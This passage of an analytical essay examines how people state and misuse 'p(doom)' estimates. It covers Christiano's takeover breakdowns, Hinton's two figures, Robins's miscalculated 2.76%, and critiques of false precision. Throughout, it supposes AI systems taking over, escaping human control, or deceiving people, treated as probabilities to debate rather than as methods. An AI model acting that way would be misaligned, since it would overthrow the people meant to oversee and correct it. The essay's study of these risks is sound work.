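He also answers people who say that enthusiasts use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He writes that citing Yoshua Bengio's 20% is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming. It isn't an argument, but it tells you that experts have arguments you could read. Although this is partly fair, climatologists overwhelmingly agree with one another, whereas LeCun's number is 0.01%. A listener who takes Bengio's number as a reason to read him should read LeCun for the same reason, and will then have to judge their arguments without help from the numbers.

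### One bit

Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on Doom Debates for a p(doom), makes a much smaller claim. Replying to a LessWrong post that called p(doom) a dumb meme, he agreed that it would be one if most people put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10% and 90%, because it wouldn't be worth debating whether 30% or 70% was the better figure. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. They either get stuck on what a probability means or give a figure like 0.1%, which he thinks is crazy.

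Shapira therefore says the answer gives only about one bit of information, but an important one. A bit here is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, unlike the bits in which Yudkowsky measured dignity. If a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a guest is inside or outside it gives about 0.92 bits, so Shapira's estimate is accurate. If only one guest in a hundred fell outside it, the question would give 0.08 bits, and he would be right to drop it.

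Shapira's best example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, and Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House. Shapira thought their argument became much clearer once Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and Ball gave one below 0.1%. He thinks this difference explains why they favor different policies.

Ball's 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999 and Tegmark's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so Ball would have to double his odds about thirteen times to reach Tegmark's. Going from 30% to 70% takes fewer than two and a half doublings. A difference of this size also matters for policy in Jones's model, where the recommended spending at Ball's figure is zero.

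It's less clear that the numbers caused the guests' policy views. Someone who opposes regulation or wants a ban for other reasons has a motive to settle on a p(doom) that supports that position. Shapira could test his view by asking each guest what policy they would support if they accepted the other's number. If Ball still opposed Tegmark's policies with a p(doom) of 90%, the disagreement would be about something else, such as whether the policies would work or how much they would restrict freedom.

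### Deciding what to talk about next

Shapira uses the answer to learn where a guest stands before a debate. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, describes the same use in conversations with people who work at leading AI companies. If an employee says 80%, the writer goes straight to discussing what someone in that position should do, since they already agree about the danger. If the answer is under 1%, the writer talks about the danger itself, assuming the employee probably doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways".

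The first inference is sound, but the second is doubtful. A low number can come from ignorance, but LeCun has argued about these ideas in public for years, and Vardi agreed to "less than one percent" after signing the statement on extinction risk. Treating a low number as a sign of ignorance would lead the writer to explain arguments that such people have already rejected. The post's other suggestion, asking "why?" after hearing a number, works better.

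The writer doesn't think p(doom) is much use between two people who both know the basics, and would rather they discuss how the world might survive and how likely particular events are if others happen first. With everyone else, a stated number can get people to take the subject seriously. The post cites Geoffrey Hinton's belief that the chance of AI killing everyone is over 50%, noting that the founder of a field seldom regrets his life's work. Hinton's usual figure is lower, at 10–20%, but it would work nearly as well.

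A comment under the post shows how a number helps people find a disagreement. The writer gave a p(doom) of about 80% and attributed most of the remaining 20% to the US government preventing anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, and a little to being wrong about everything. A reader noticed that this left very little room for AI research to stall, which the reader thought at least 10–20% likely, perhaps because AI that could match people would need too much energy to run. The reader couldn't have noticed this if the writer had only said "I'm very worried". The writer answered both of the reader's examples but declined to discuss the subject further, and admitted to being "widely uncalibrated" on such questions.

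Numbers can also help people keep track of their own beliefs. One forecaster on LessWrong wrote that seeing their p(doom) rise from 70% to 80% made them think harder about whether they were doing the most useful work, and that a later fall to 60% made them more confident in what they had chosen. They also said that neither change affected what they ought to do. Changes this small may not mean much. *What is "p(doom)"?* warns that a person's figure can drift with whatever they are thinking about, even without new evidence.

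### "I'm worried about AI"

The post that Shapira was answering called p(doom) hopelessly vague because "doom" covers so many outcomes and deadlines. One reader replied that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague. Two people who say 50% may not mean quite the same thing, but both are giving an alarming number, while "worried" could describe someone at 2% or at 90%. Another reader asked what people should say instead, since most conversations allow only one sentence, and phrases like "I take the risk seriously" also imply a probability but leave the listener to guess it.

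A third reader makes a more practical argument. Many people who work on AI safety are cheerful and rarely mention how much danger they think everyone is in, partly because they have said it so often and don't want to sound like propagandists. If you ask them how high the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. Asking for their p(doom) usually gets them to say what they actually think, even if they first say they dislike the question.

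The post's writer answered that vague statements are fine as long as everyone can tell they're vague. Someone who hears "I'm worried" knows they haven't learned much, but someone who hears "40%" may wrongly think they have understood. This is a good point, but in the NATO experiment, people also misunderstood a word whose definition they had just read. One reader's simple fix for direct conversations was to define the number when giving it, for example as "the chance that all of us die within a generation" of superintelligence, and to note that other bad outcomes are also likely.

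## The case against one unconditional number

People often give a p(doom) without defining it, though a definition takes only one sentence. Isaac King, who had argued about AI risk at length on Twitter, warned in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people who seem to disagree about one probability may unknowingly be estimating different things.

### What the term may mean

King lists four things that someone might mean by p(doom):

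- AI kills us within 5 to 10 years.
- AI kills us within 80 to 200 years.
- If someone builds AGI, we die shortly afterwards.
- If someone builds superintelligence, we die shortly afterwards.

He says there are about ten more. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us, and many people also count nuclear war and climate change.

People who disagree about these probabilities may be disagreeing about different facts. King mentions three open questions: whether language models can become AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, and how hard a superintelligence would be to align. Someone who thinks language models can't become AGI should give a low p(doom) for the next ten years, but might still put the risk at 90% if superintelligence is built.

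A commenter under King's post invented a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both expect people to lose control to AI but consider extinction unlikely. Alice counts losing control as doom, so she says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects people to stay in control, but he thinks there is a 95% chance that they won't. They disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable, but neither of them mentions it.

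The LessWrong post that called p(doom) a dumb meme, to which Shapira replied, describes people its writer has met who define doom even more narrowly. They think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but would keep a few thousand people for science or for trade with aliens, so they put their p(doom) at about 0%. Killing 99.999% of today's population would leave about 82,000 people.

Some definitions are much broader. In *Taboo P(doom)*, Nathan Barnard complains that the term can include a future in which everyone lives a very good life but humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value it could have created. Some utilitarians would consider that an enormous loss because they care about all the happy people who could have existed. Barnard points out that preventing it would probably take different measures from preventing extinction, even if people gave both the same probability.

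The usual reply is to define p(doom) when asking for it, which can work well. One commenter took part in the X-Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters tried to change one another's minds about threats to humanity. He found it frustrating to argue about a well-defined p(doom), but he learned from it that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century. If p(doom) had been undefined, the participants could have spent that time arguing about what counts as doom.

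### Christiano's breakdown

Paul Christiano's estimates of April 2023 show what a well-defined answer looks like. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and he thought the question had many versions with different answers. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out how his figures fit together. His totals of 22% for takeover, 20% for most people dying and 46% for a ruined future overlap, but they imply roughly this division:

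| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| AI doesn't take over, but most people die some other way, such as in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Neither happens, but humanity irreversibly ruins its future | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Readers can add up the rows that match their own definition of doom. In more than half of Christiano's 46%, most people are still alive. He gave no separate estimate for extinction, but he put the probability that more than half of people die at 20%. His probability of extinction should therefore be no higher than that, at least for the first ten years after powerful AI arrives.

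Christiano also split the 22% for takeover into 15% for AI systems that people build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs build later. He said only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that estimate.

Readers still found gaps in Christiano's definitions. One asked whether extinction includes a case where AI leaves so few people alive that humanity dies out a generation later. Another noticed that the 11% for deaths in a takeover covers only the ten years after powerful AI arrives, while the 22% for takeover has no deadline, so the first two rows of the table may not be exactly equal. Christiano thought nearly all of the takeover risk falls within those ten years, which would make the error small. His definitions work well enough in a blog post, but five rows are too many to recite in conversation.

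### Two people who say 30%

Two people can agree on a definition of doom, both put p(doom) at 30%, and still want very different things done.

A is sure that someone will build superintelligence. She thinks there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will coordinate to handle it safely. She puts doom at 10% if they do and 50% if they don't:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

B gives superintelligence only a one in three chance of being built. If someone does build it, he puts doom at 90%, whether or not anyone coordinates:

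⅓ × 90% = 30%

The table shows how each of them would respond to news.

| What they learn | A's p(doom) | B's p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and companies will coordinate | 10% | 30% |
| They won't coordinate | 50% | 30% |
| Someone is about to build superintelligence | 30% | 90% |
| Nobody will ever build it | A is sure this won't happen | 0% |

A should work hard for a coordination agreement because it would cut her estimate by 20 points, but B has no reason to. If a company announces that it will have superintelligence next month, B's estimate triples and A's doesn't change.

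The conditions need definitions too. In this example, "coordinate" means handling superintelligence safely once it is on the way. It doesn't include a treaty that stopped anyone from building superintelligence, which would cut B's estimate to zero. Christiano put the risk of takeover at 50% with no policy effort, then explained in a comment that it's hard to say what "no policy effort whatsoever" means, or whether companies' voluntary measures count. If nobody ever made any effort to avoid a takeover, he would put the risk at more like 80–90%.

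B's zero also depends on leaving out every danger except superintelligence. hadad (2026), in *P(doom | no AGI) > 0*, agrees that AGI is by far the most likely thing to kill humanity in the next five years. But if the world stopped all AI development, hadad thinks there is a very good chance that researchers would learn to make mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) in 10 to 20 years, and that someone would later release it and kill everyone. If p(doom) covers every cause, stopping AI might increase it. A commenter under King's post gave toy numbers, including a 5% chance that AI causes an avoidable catastrophe and a 15% chance that it prevents one, and asked what single number could sum that up.

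Some people who exchange p(doom)s think this is obvious. One LessWrong reader was surprised that anyone traded the numbers except to open a much longer discussion, and said most people won't answer without first giving a timeline and a couple of conditions. That may be true among careful people talking face to face, but newspapers often drop the conditions when they quote people who stated them.

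### What happened to Christiano's conditions

Christiano has revised part of his 2023 breakdown. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), published on 9 September, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These were all-things-considered estimates, which he said showed roughly how big he thought the problem was. His 2023 estimate of 22% for takeover had no deadline. If loss of control and takeover are much the same outcome, he now puts the risk over three years at about two thirds of his earlier estimate for all time. He also expects the annual risk to rise, since his figures imply about 6% in each of the second and third years.

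In November Christiano gave several more figures, but none for the other parts of the old 46%. He delivered the opening 2026 Hinton Lecture in Toronto on the 10th, and Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with him, *Paul Christiano*, on the 16th (Patel, 2026).

| Occasion | Figure | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
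| Lecture | "maybe 20 percent" | within a year, you are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage | none |
| Interview | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover within a year | none |
| Interview | "significantly more than a 10% risk" | AI takeover within a year | developers go full speed ahead without precautions |
| Interview | "maybe a 1/3 chance" | someone builds superintelligence within a year | developers don't slow down |

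The figures are reasonably consistent. The 20% should be higher than the 10% because it covers collateral damage as well as takeover. The one in three assumes that developers don't slow down, while the 10% allows for the possibility that they will, so it would be a mistake to divide the 10% by the one in three and conclude that Christiano puts the risk from superintelligence at 30%.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, opens by saying that a coin flip may be the best odds humanity gets of averting a takeover "over the next year or so", and gives Christiano's condition only in a quotation further down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) includes a condition, that the labs fail to take proactive steps, and gives the deadline as three years. Someone who read only the opening of Wilkins's article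 would think Christiano considers a takeover within about a year as likely as not.

The headlines also made the estimate in the interview sound more precise than it was. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) rounds Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" to "about 10%". In terms of ratios, the halfway point between 1% and 10% is about 3.2%, so even the 4% he gave in September is more like 10% than 1%. He may have raised his estimate since then, as Constantin reports that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month had influenced Christiano's view, but he could have said the same words without changing his mind.

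Another remark from the lecture is less precise than it sounds. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano telling the audience that this was true for "most people in this room". The claim only requires an AI accident to be likelier than cancer, heart disease or any other single cause, so it could be true even if most of them die of something else.

### Yudkowsky's five objections

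Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism did a lot to popularise the p(doom) question, gave a numbered list of reasons for disliking it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces the list, and commenters there answered several of his points.

1. "You want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom if people take a particular course of action. The post's writer would at least separate the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the separate figure could greatly overstate the danger. Other people would then quote it as a forecast of what will happen, as Wilkins did with the coin flip.

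2. People with the same number "may have wildly different models", as A and B do. A commenter who constantly thinks about takeover in conditional terms, for example how likely it is if the leading company has three years' lead, still considered "What's your P(AI takeover)" a totally reasonable question. The commenter thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk without ever giving a bottom line, and found the objection odd from somebody with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's.

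3. The underlying intuitions are rough, and forcing them into numbers "may do violence to your own mind". A reader who had often seen Yudkowsky say this wanted a proper defence of it, since numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Another reader replied that a probability is like the concluding sentence of an essay, a summary of someone's thoughts rather than something to calculate with. If that's right, Jones shouldn't be turning p(doom) into a share of GDP.

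4. Most people haven't had the basic training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to give a meaningful number. The post's writer thought they should therefore give ranges, such as "somewhere between X and Y%", and no more precision than their record supports. He still preferred ranges to words like "probably".

5. The number's real social role is as "some sort of weird astrological sign". King makes a similar charge when he calls the term a shibboleth. It could be true even if everyone defined their terms and stated their conditions.

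The third objection has some force for Yudkowsky himself. He measured dignity in log odds but never published a starting figure.

### Fatalism

A p(doom) can also suggest that the outcome is out of anyone's hands. After months of thinking about the danger in 2023, the scientist Michael Nielsen came to believe that it was real but refused to give a number. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) says that people's choices can make doom almost inevitable within decades or extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with the term because staff at AI companies often talked as if their p(doom) were fixed, when their own decisions could raise or lower it. He calls it a conceptual hazard, meaning that just using the concept can lead people into mistakes.

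Nielsen grew up worrying about the ozone hole and watched governments largely solve the problem with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. If someone had asked a diplomat in 1985 for her p(ozone disaster), her answer would have depended mostly on whether governments would agree to a treaty, which was what she was supposed to be working on.

The writer of the "dumb meme" post argues that a low number can even convey the opposite of what someone believes. He has met people who think that charging ahead with superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but say their p(doom) is low because humanity isn't that stupid and will slow down. Suppose one of them puts doom at 90% if companies race ahead and 2% if they slow down, and is 95% sure that they will slow down:

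0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.4%

If company bosses hear "about 6%" and relax, the chance of slowing down might fall to 50%. The same person's p(doom) would then be 46%. Her original estimate accurately summarized her beliefs, but giving it without the condition would have helped make it wrong.

A pessimistic forecast can have a similar effect. The writer imagines telling his wife that they have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years. She might take it as a sign that he isn't committed and answer 14%, which would raise his estimate. He thinks heads of companies or governments do the same when they announce that they don't expect their rivals to slow down, because the rivals will reasonably conclude that the speaker won't either.

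Not everyone thinks a number has to sound fatalistic. The post asks readers for the probability that they will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, to show that this is a question about what they want to do. One reader answered near 0%, since he was alone, typing, and had no plan to speak. The writer agreed that people can have probabilities for things they control, but said the probability comes after the choice, and someone who begins with a forecast may forget that there is a choice to make.

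A reader of Nielsen's notes compared p(doom) to asking "Does it look like we are going to win the war?" The answer depends on what your side does, but the question is still sensible, and a pessimistic answer can be a reason to fight harder. The reader worried more about estimates that are too low. Someone at an AI company who believes things will probably turn out fine has little reason to risk their position by causing trouble. Staying quiet may be defensible if the risk is 5%, but much less so if doom is the default outcome. Nielsen would probably answer that the people he met at AI companies weren't fighting harder.

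Defenders of the number also argue that one person's choices barely affect it. A LessWrong reader estimated that p(doom) differs by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible behaviour, so it hardly matters whether his estimate allows for his own actions. Another reader was asked, when he raised the fatalism objection in conversations, whether he really thought he could change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of per cent. He admitted that this was "a pretty good reply".

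That leaves the question of what people can do together. Someone else in the discussion answered that "we" consists of many individuals and compared it to voting, where a single vote hardly ever decides the result even though the votes together determine it. By Gowers's measure, even 0.01 percentage points isn't negligible, because it amounts to about 820,000 lives in expectation. Gowers's own example was a group effort. Jacob Tsimerman, who left mathematical research just after winning a Fields Medal, set up an institute in September 2026 to get mathematicians working on AI safety. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

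The reply that individuals are powerless to change the outcome is weakest for the people Nielsen was complaining about. A retired teacher can treat p(doom) much like a weather forecast, but Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI. He wrote in September that frontier developers have a lot of power to reduce the risk on their own, including by slowing down. In November he told Patel that they should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, and Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it. His 10% is therefore partly a prediction about what his own company will do. When people like him give a p(doom), the most useful follow-up question is what they would need to do to lower it.

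### Hinton's two figures

In a 2024 talk, Geoffrey Hinton gave both an independent impression of more than 50% and an all-things-considered estimate of 10–20%. He said he doesn't usually mention the higher figure because other people think the risk is lower.

People then quote whichever figure suits their argument. *If Anyone Builds It* and *In partial defence of p(doom)* give only the higher one, and Scribner gives only the lower. None of them misquotes Hinton, but their readers could come away with estimates that differ by a factor of five.

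Mixing the two kinds of figure also distorts any average. The "dumb meme" post explains this with people guessing the number of beans in a jar. One person writes down 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000, sees the first guess, decides he is probably too high and writes 3,000. His adjustment is sensible, since the average of 1,000 and 5,000 is a better estimate than either alone. But averaging the two written guesses gives 2,000, because the first guess is counted twice, which gives it three quarters of the weight and the expert's own judgement one quarter.

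The same thing can happen with p(doom). Suppose four researchers have independent impressions of 50%, 5%, 5% and 5%, which average 16%. The most worried one adjusts for his colleagues' views, as Hinton does, and publishes 16%. The others publish their own impressions of 5%. A journalist who averages the four published figures gets about 8%, half the average of the impressions. The most worried researcher's impression then has a weight of one sixteenth instead of a quarter.

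If all four made the same adjustment, they would all publish 16%. The average would be right, but the disagreement would vanish, and it would look as if four experts had independently reached the same conclusion.

The post's writer uses himself as an example. Whenever he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, without assuming some mysterious breakthrough, he fails, so in that sense his p(doom) is 100%. He says this is the number to use in an average, though his all-things-considered view is a lot lower. This advice is risky because some forecasters average log odds instead of percentages. A simple average of percentages counts his 100% like any other answer, but in log odds it is infinite and outweighs everyone else's.

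A person's starting point can also distort the figure. The writer imagines a man called Gloomer, whose sad disposition leads him to start with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He learns about a promising alignment technique and lowers the odds to 9 to 1. Asked for his p(doom), he says 90%. His remaining pessimism comes from his temperament, and the evidence he found was good news that cut the odds by a factor of 11, but the 90% sounds like terrible news about AI.

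One reader objected that taking an outside view involves more than averaging other people's opinions. To form his own outside view, he asks how relevant it is that humans met the Neanderthals, that early governments trained armies without knowing whether they would stage a coup, and that people similar to Sam Altman, Elon Musk or Donald Trump have done damage in the past. An all-things-considered view can therefore include evidence that nobody else has used. The writer conceded that he had been sloppy about this, but still thought people should keep the two kinds of view separate where they can.

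Hinton's 10–20% already allows for what his colleagues think, so it is the better figure for someone who hears from no other expert. Someone collecting estimates from many experts needs his figure above 50%, along with the other experts' independent impressions.

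## The false-precision objection

Both of Hinton's figures are his opinions, but many people who see such a number in a headline assume it was measured. Jake Gold, a software engineer who helped to launch the social network Bluesky, objected to such numbers within days of Evan Hubinger's post. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) writes that a percentage implies expertise and evidence, and that nobody has enough of either to put a number on extinction by AI. In the arguments over Covid-19, by contrast, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology. Gold wants people at AI companies to keep warning the public and explaining how things could go wrong, but without the percentage.

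Amanda Shendruk made the same complaint two days later and called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She says that only the speaker's reputation supports the number, because there is no method behind it. In her view, averaging many experts' answers doesn't help, since that turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. Decimal places are only a small part of the objection, since Gold thinks Hubinger claims too much even with a figure as rough as "over 10%".

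### Where a probability could come from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They largely agree with Scott Alexander that a one-time event can have a probability, and they don't object to companies using forecasts privately. They are concerned about governments using them, because a government has to justify a policy to the people it hurts, such as those who would lose access to openly released AI models. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, you would ask why. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify such a forecast, and think all three fail for AI.

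One way to justify a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and this group of drivers is called a reference class. Somebody always has to choose the class, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI differs from other subjects only in degree here. For car accidents, two sensible choices might give answers 20% apart. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

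The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Freitas Groff (2023) used different classes, and different ways of combining them, to get a starting estimate for human extinction by AGI before 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. This range mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the exercise was still informative because most of the classes don't support a probability above 50%. Anyone who estimates 95% therefore needs an argument that goes well beyond precedent. Freitas Groff also thought precedent was enough to justify concern without any speculation.

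A probability can also be calculated from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin farming. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and the estimate has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

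That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures so low that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't tell them from zero on the chart. The gap was at least a hundredfold, and it remained after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Participants' written reasons were often stories, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

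### Why a good track record isn't enough

Superforecasters earned their title on questions about elections, wars and treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this record is not a good reason to trust them on AI, just as someone who is excellent at calling elections wouldn't convince you that aliens are about to land. They also make a less obvious, mathematical argument.

Suppose two forecasters have separate lists of events and know the true chance of every event on them, with those chances spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always states the true chance. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Their answers differ on only about one question in a hundred. On those questions, the 1% floor worsens her Brier score by about 0.00003 on average, or 0.0000003 per question over the whole list. Luck moves individual scores by far more, so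 you would need something like a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead.

So a forecaster could exaggerate a tiny risk ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record. This is a strong argument against using past scores to choose between 1% and 0.0001%. It is weaker in the range that most of the public argument is about, because a forecaster who says 30% on ordinary questions when the true probability is 3% will soon have a poor record.

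Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasters have a reason to lean high. Some tournaments use a logarithmic score, which has an unlimited penalty for saying 0% if the event then happens. A forecaster who finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected score by stating their average, 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four. But the average is also the correct figure for working out expected deaths, so this isn't really a bias.

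They find it hard to avoid numbers themselves. When Lina Khan called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they replied that this was "about a thousandfold higher" than anything they would call techno-optimism, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%.

### Can a p(doom) be wrong?

The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* takes its title from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for a paper too far from any evidence to refute. It contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who found from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the registers would have shown his mistake. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had said that Covid-19 killed 10% of the people it infected instead of 1%, hospital data would have exposed the error. But someone can replace a story about deceptive AI with one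 about competition for resources and raise their p(doom) from 5% to 7.5% without any fact contradicting either number.

The writer accepts that researchers learn real things about AI, such as when a model deceives people or how training fails, but says they have no tested model for turning those findings into a probability of extinction. Epidemiologists had models that predicted Covid-19 deaths from hospital admissions, and they could compare the predictions with the actual deaths. Without such a model, the writer argues, even a correct p(doom) would be correct by luck.

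The writer uses a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Risk means you can calculate the odds, as at a roulette table, while uncertainty means nobody understands the situation well enough to do so. On this view, p(doom) treats uncertainty as if it were risk.

The essay overstates one point when it asks what outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. No outcome could, but the same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The difference is that a rain forecaster can build up a track record, and nobody can do that for extinction.

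### A p(doom) of 2.76%

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published a post whose title, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, invites the objection. Robins (2025) worked through the "Doom Train", Liron Shapira's list of eleven claims that would each give some reason to expect survival, put a probability on nearly all of them, and came to 30.63%.

His stage estimates give about the same total if doom can happen in two ways. Both require AGI by 2040 (85%) that can go far beyond human intelligence (99%) and threaten people physically (99%). The combined probability of these shared conditions is 83.3%.

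- **The AI turns against people.** Intelligence doesn't make it good (70%), it wants to conquer the universe (50%) and attempts to align it fail (80%), which together come to 28%. People then fail to stop it (80%) and it doesn't spare them (99%). The result is 0.833 × 0.28 × 0.8 × 0.99 = 18.5%.
- **The AI doesn't turn against people, but the future goes badly anyway.** He gives this a 20% chance, so the result is 0.833 × 0.72 × 0.2 = 12%.

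Robins told readers that his final figure was the chance that "you and everybody you love will be dead in the next 15 years". But about two fifths of it seems to come from the second route, where his 20% is just the chance that an aligned superintelligence doesn't lead to a "utopian future". Everybody could still be alive in a world that falls short of utopia. He based the 20% on "nothing but vibes".

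He then thought that 30.63% sounded too high and multiplied it by three discounts: 0.75 because past prophecies of doom have all failed, 0.2 because superforecasters aren't very worried, and 0.6 because neither AI developers nor governments were behaving as if they expected to die. The discounts multiply to 0.09, which reduced his estimate to 2.76%.

He called these discounts Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. A 30.63% chance is odds of about 0.44 to 1, and multiplying those by 0.09 gives 0.04 to 1, or 3.8%. Using his method correctly would therefore have changed the answer by a full percentage point, yet he gave it in the title to a hundredth of a point. As a reader pointed out, his version also capped the answer at 9%, even if he had been certain of doom at every stage.

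The table shows how the final figure changes when each of his judgements moves by ten percentage points (or 0.1 for the discounts). The starting point is 2.7% because the two routes above come to 30.5%, not 30.63%.

| Judgement | Robins's figure | Final p(doom) if he were more worried | Final p(doom) if he were less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2040 | 85% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Intelligence doesn't bring moral goodness | 70% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
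| The AI wants to conquer the universe | 50% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Attempts to align it fail | 80% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| People fail to stop it | 80% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The future goes badly anyway | 20% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Discount for past prophecies | 0.75 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Discount for superforecasters | 0.2 | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Discount for insiders | 0.6 | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| All nine at once | | 9.2% | 0.5% |

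No single stage changes the result very much. On Shapira's show, Robins and Shapira spent the longest part of the early discussion on whether intelligence brings moral goodness, which Robins put at 30% and Shapira at 2%. Adopting Shapira's number would have raised the final figure only from 2.7% to 3.2%. The discount for superforecasters matters far more, and it is a guess about whom to trust. If all nine judgements lean the same way, as is plausible for a pessimist or an optimist, the highest answer is about 19 times the lowest.

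Shapira himself doubts that anyone should multiply the stages. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he tells Robins that the stages aren't independent events and that a proper model would have something like 11,000 of them instead of 11. By the end of that conversation, Robins's p(doom) had risen from about 3% to 8%, mostly because he changed the discounts.

A year later he was at more than double that. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports that his estimate before any discount had risen modestly, from about 37.5% in the last version of the old post to 42.2%. With the old discounts that would have given 3.8%. But he had decided that the discounts were a mistake, and instead took an average that gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters and 40% to himself. For the superforecasters he used 0.88%, their median estimate that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by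 2050:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives 4.9%, so the choice between two standard ways of averaging changes his p(doom) by more than twelve points. A year of news about AI changed his original estimate by less than five points.

The posts are still useful. Robins says he isn't confident in either number, and he rightly treats it as a warning sign that he had expected 1–5% before he began. He laid out his assumptions so that people could attack them, and commenters found the weak discounts, which they couldn't have done with a bare "about 3%".

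### Do people trust a precise number more?

Gold assumes that a number makes a warning sound more expert, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people have a strong bias towards quantified risks. They cite no experiments for this, but psychologists have run some relevant ones.

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people take a precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is confident. In *The Too-Much-Precision Effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) ran five negotiation experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs in fields such as property and jewellery. The more precise an opening price was, the more it influenced the amateurs. With experts, precision helped up to a point and then backfired, because they saw too much of it as a sign of incompetence. Prices aren't probabilities, but it would be unsurprising if a figure such as 2.76%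 impressed newspaper readers and put off statisticians.

Admitting uncertainty seems to hurt speakers' credibility less than many of them fear. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports similar results from about 4,800 participants, who thought less of advisers who said they weren't sure, but not of advisers who gave ranges or probabilities.

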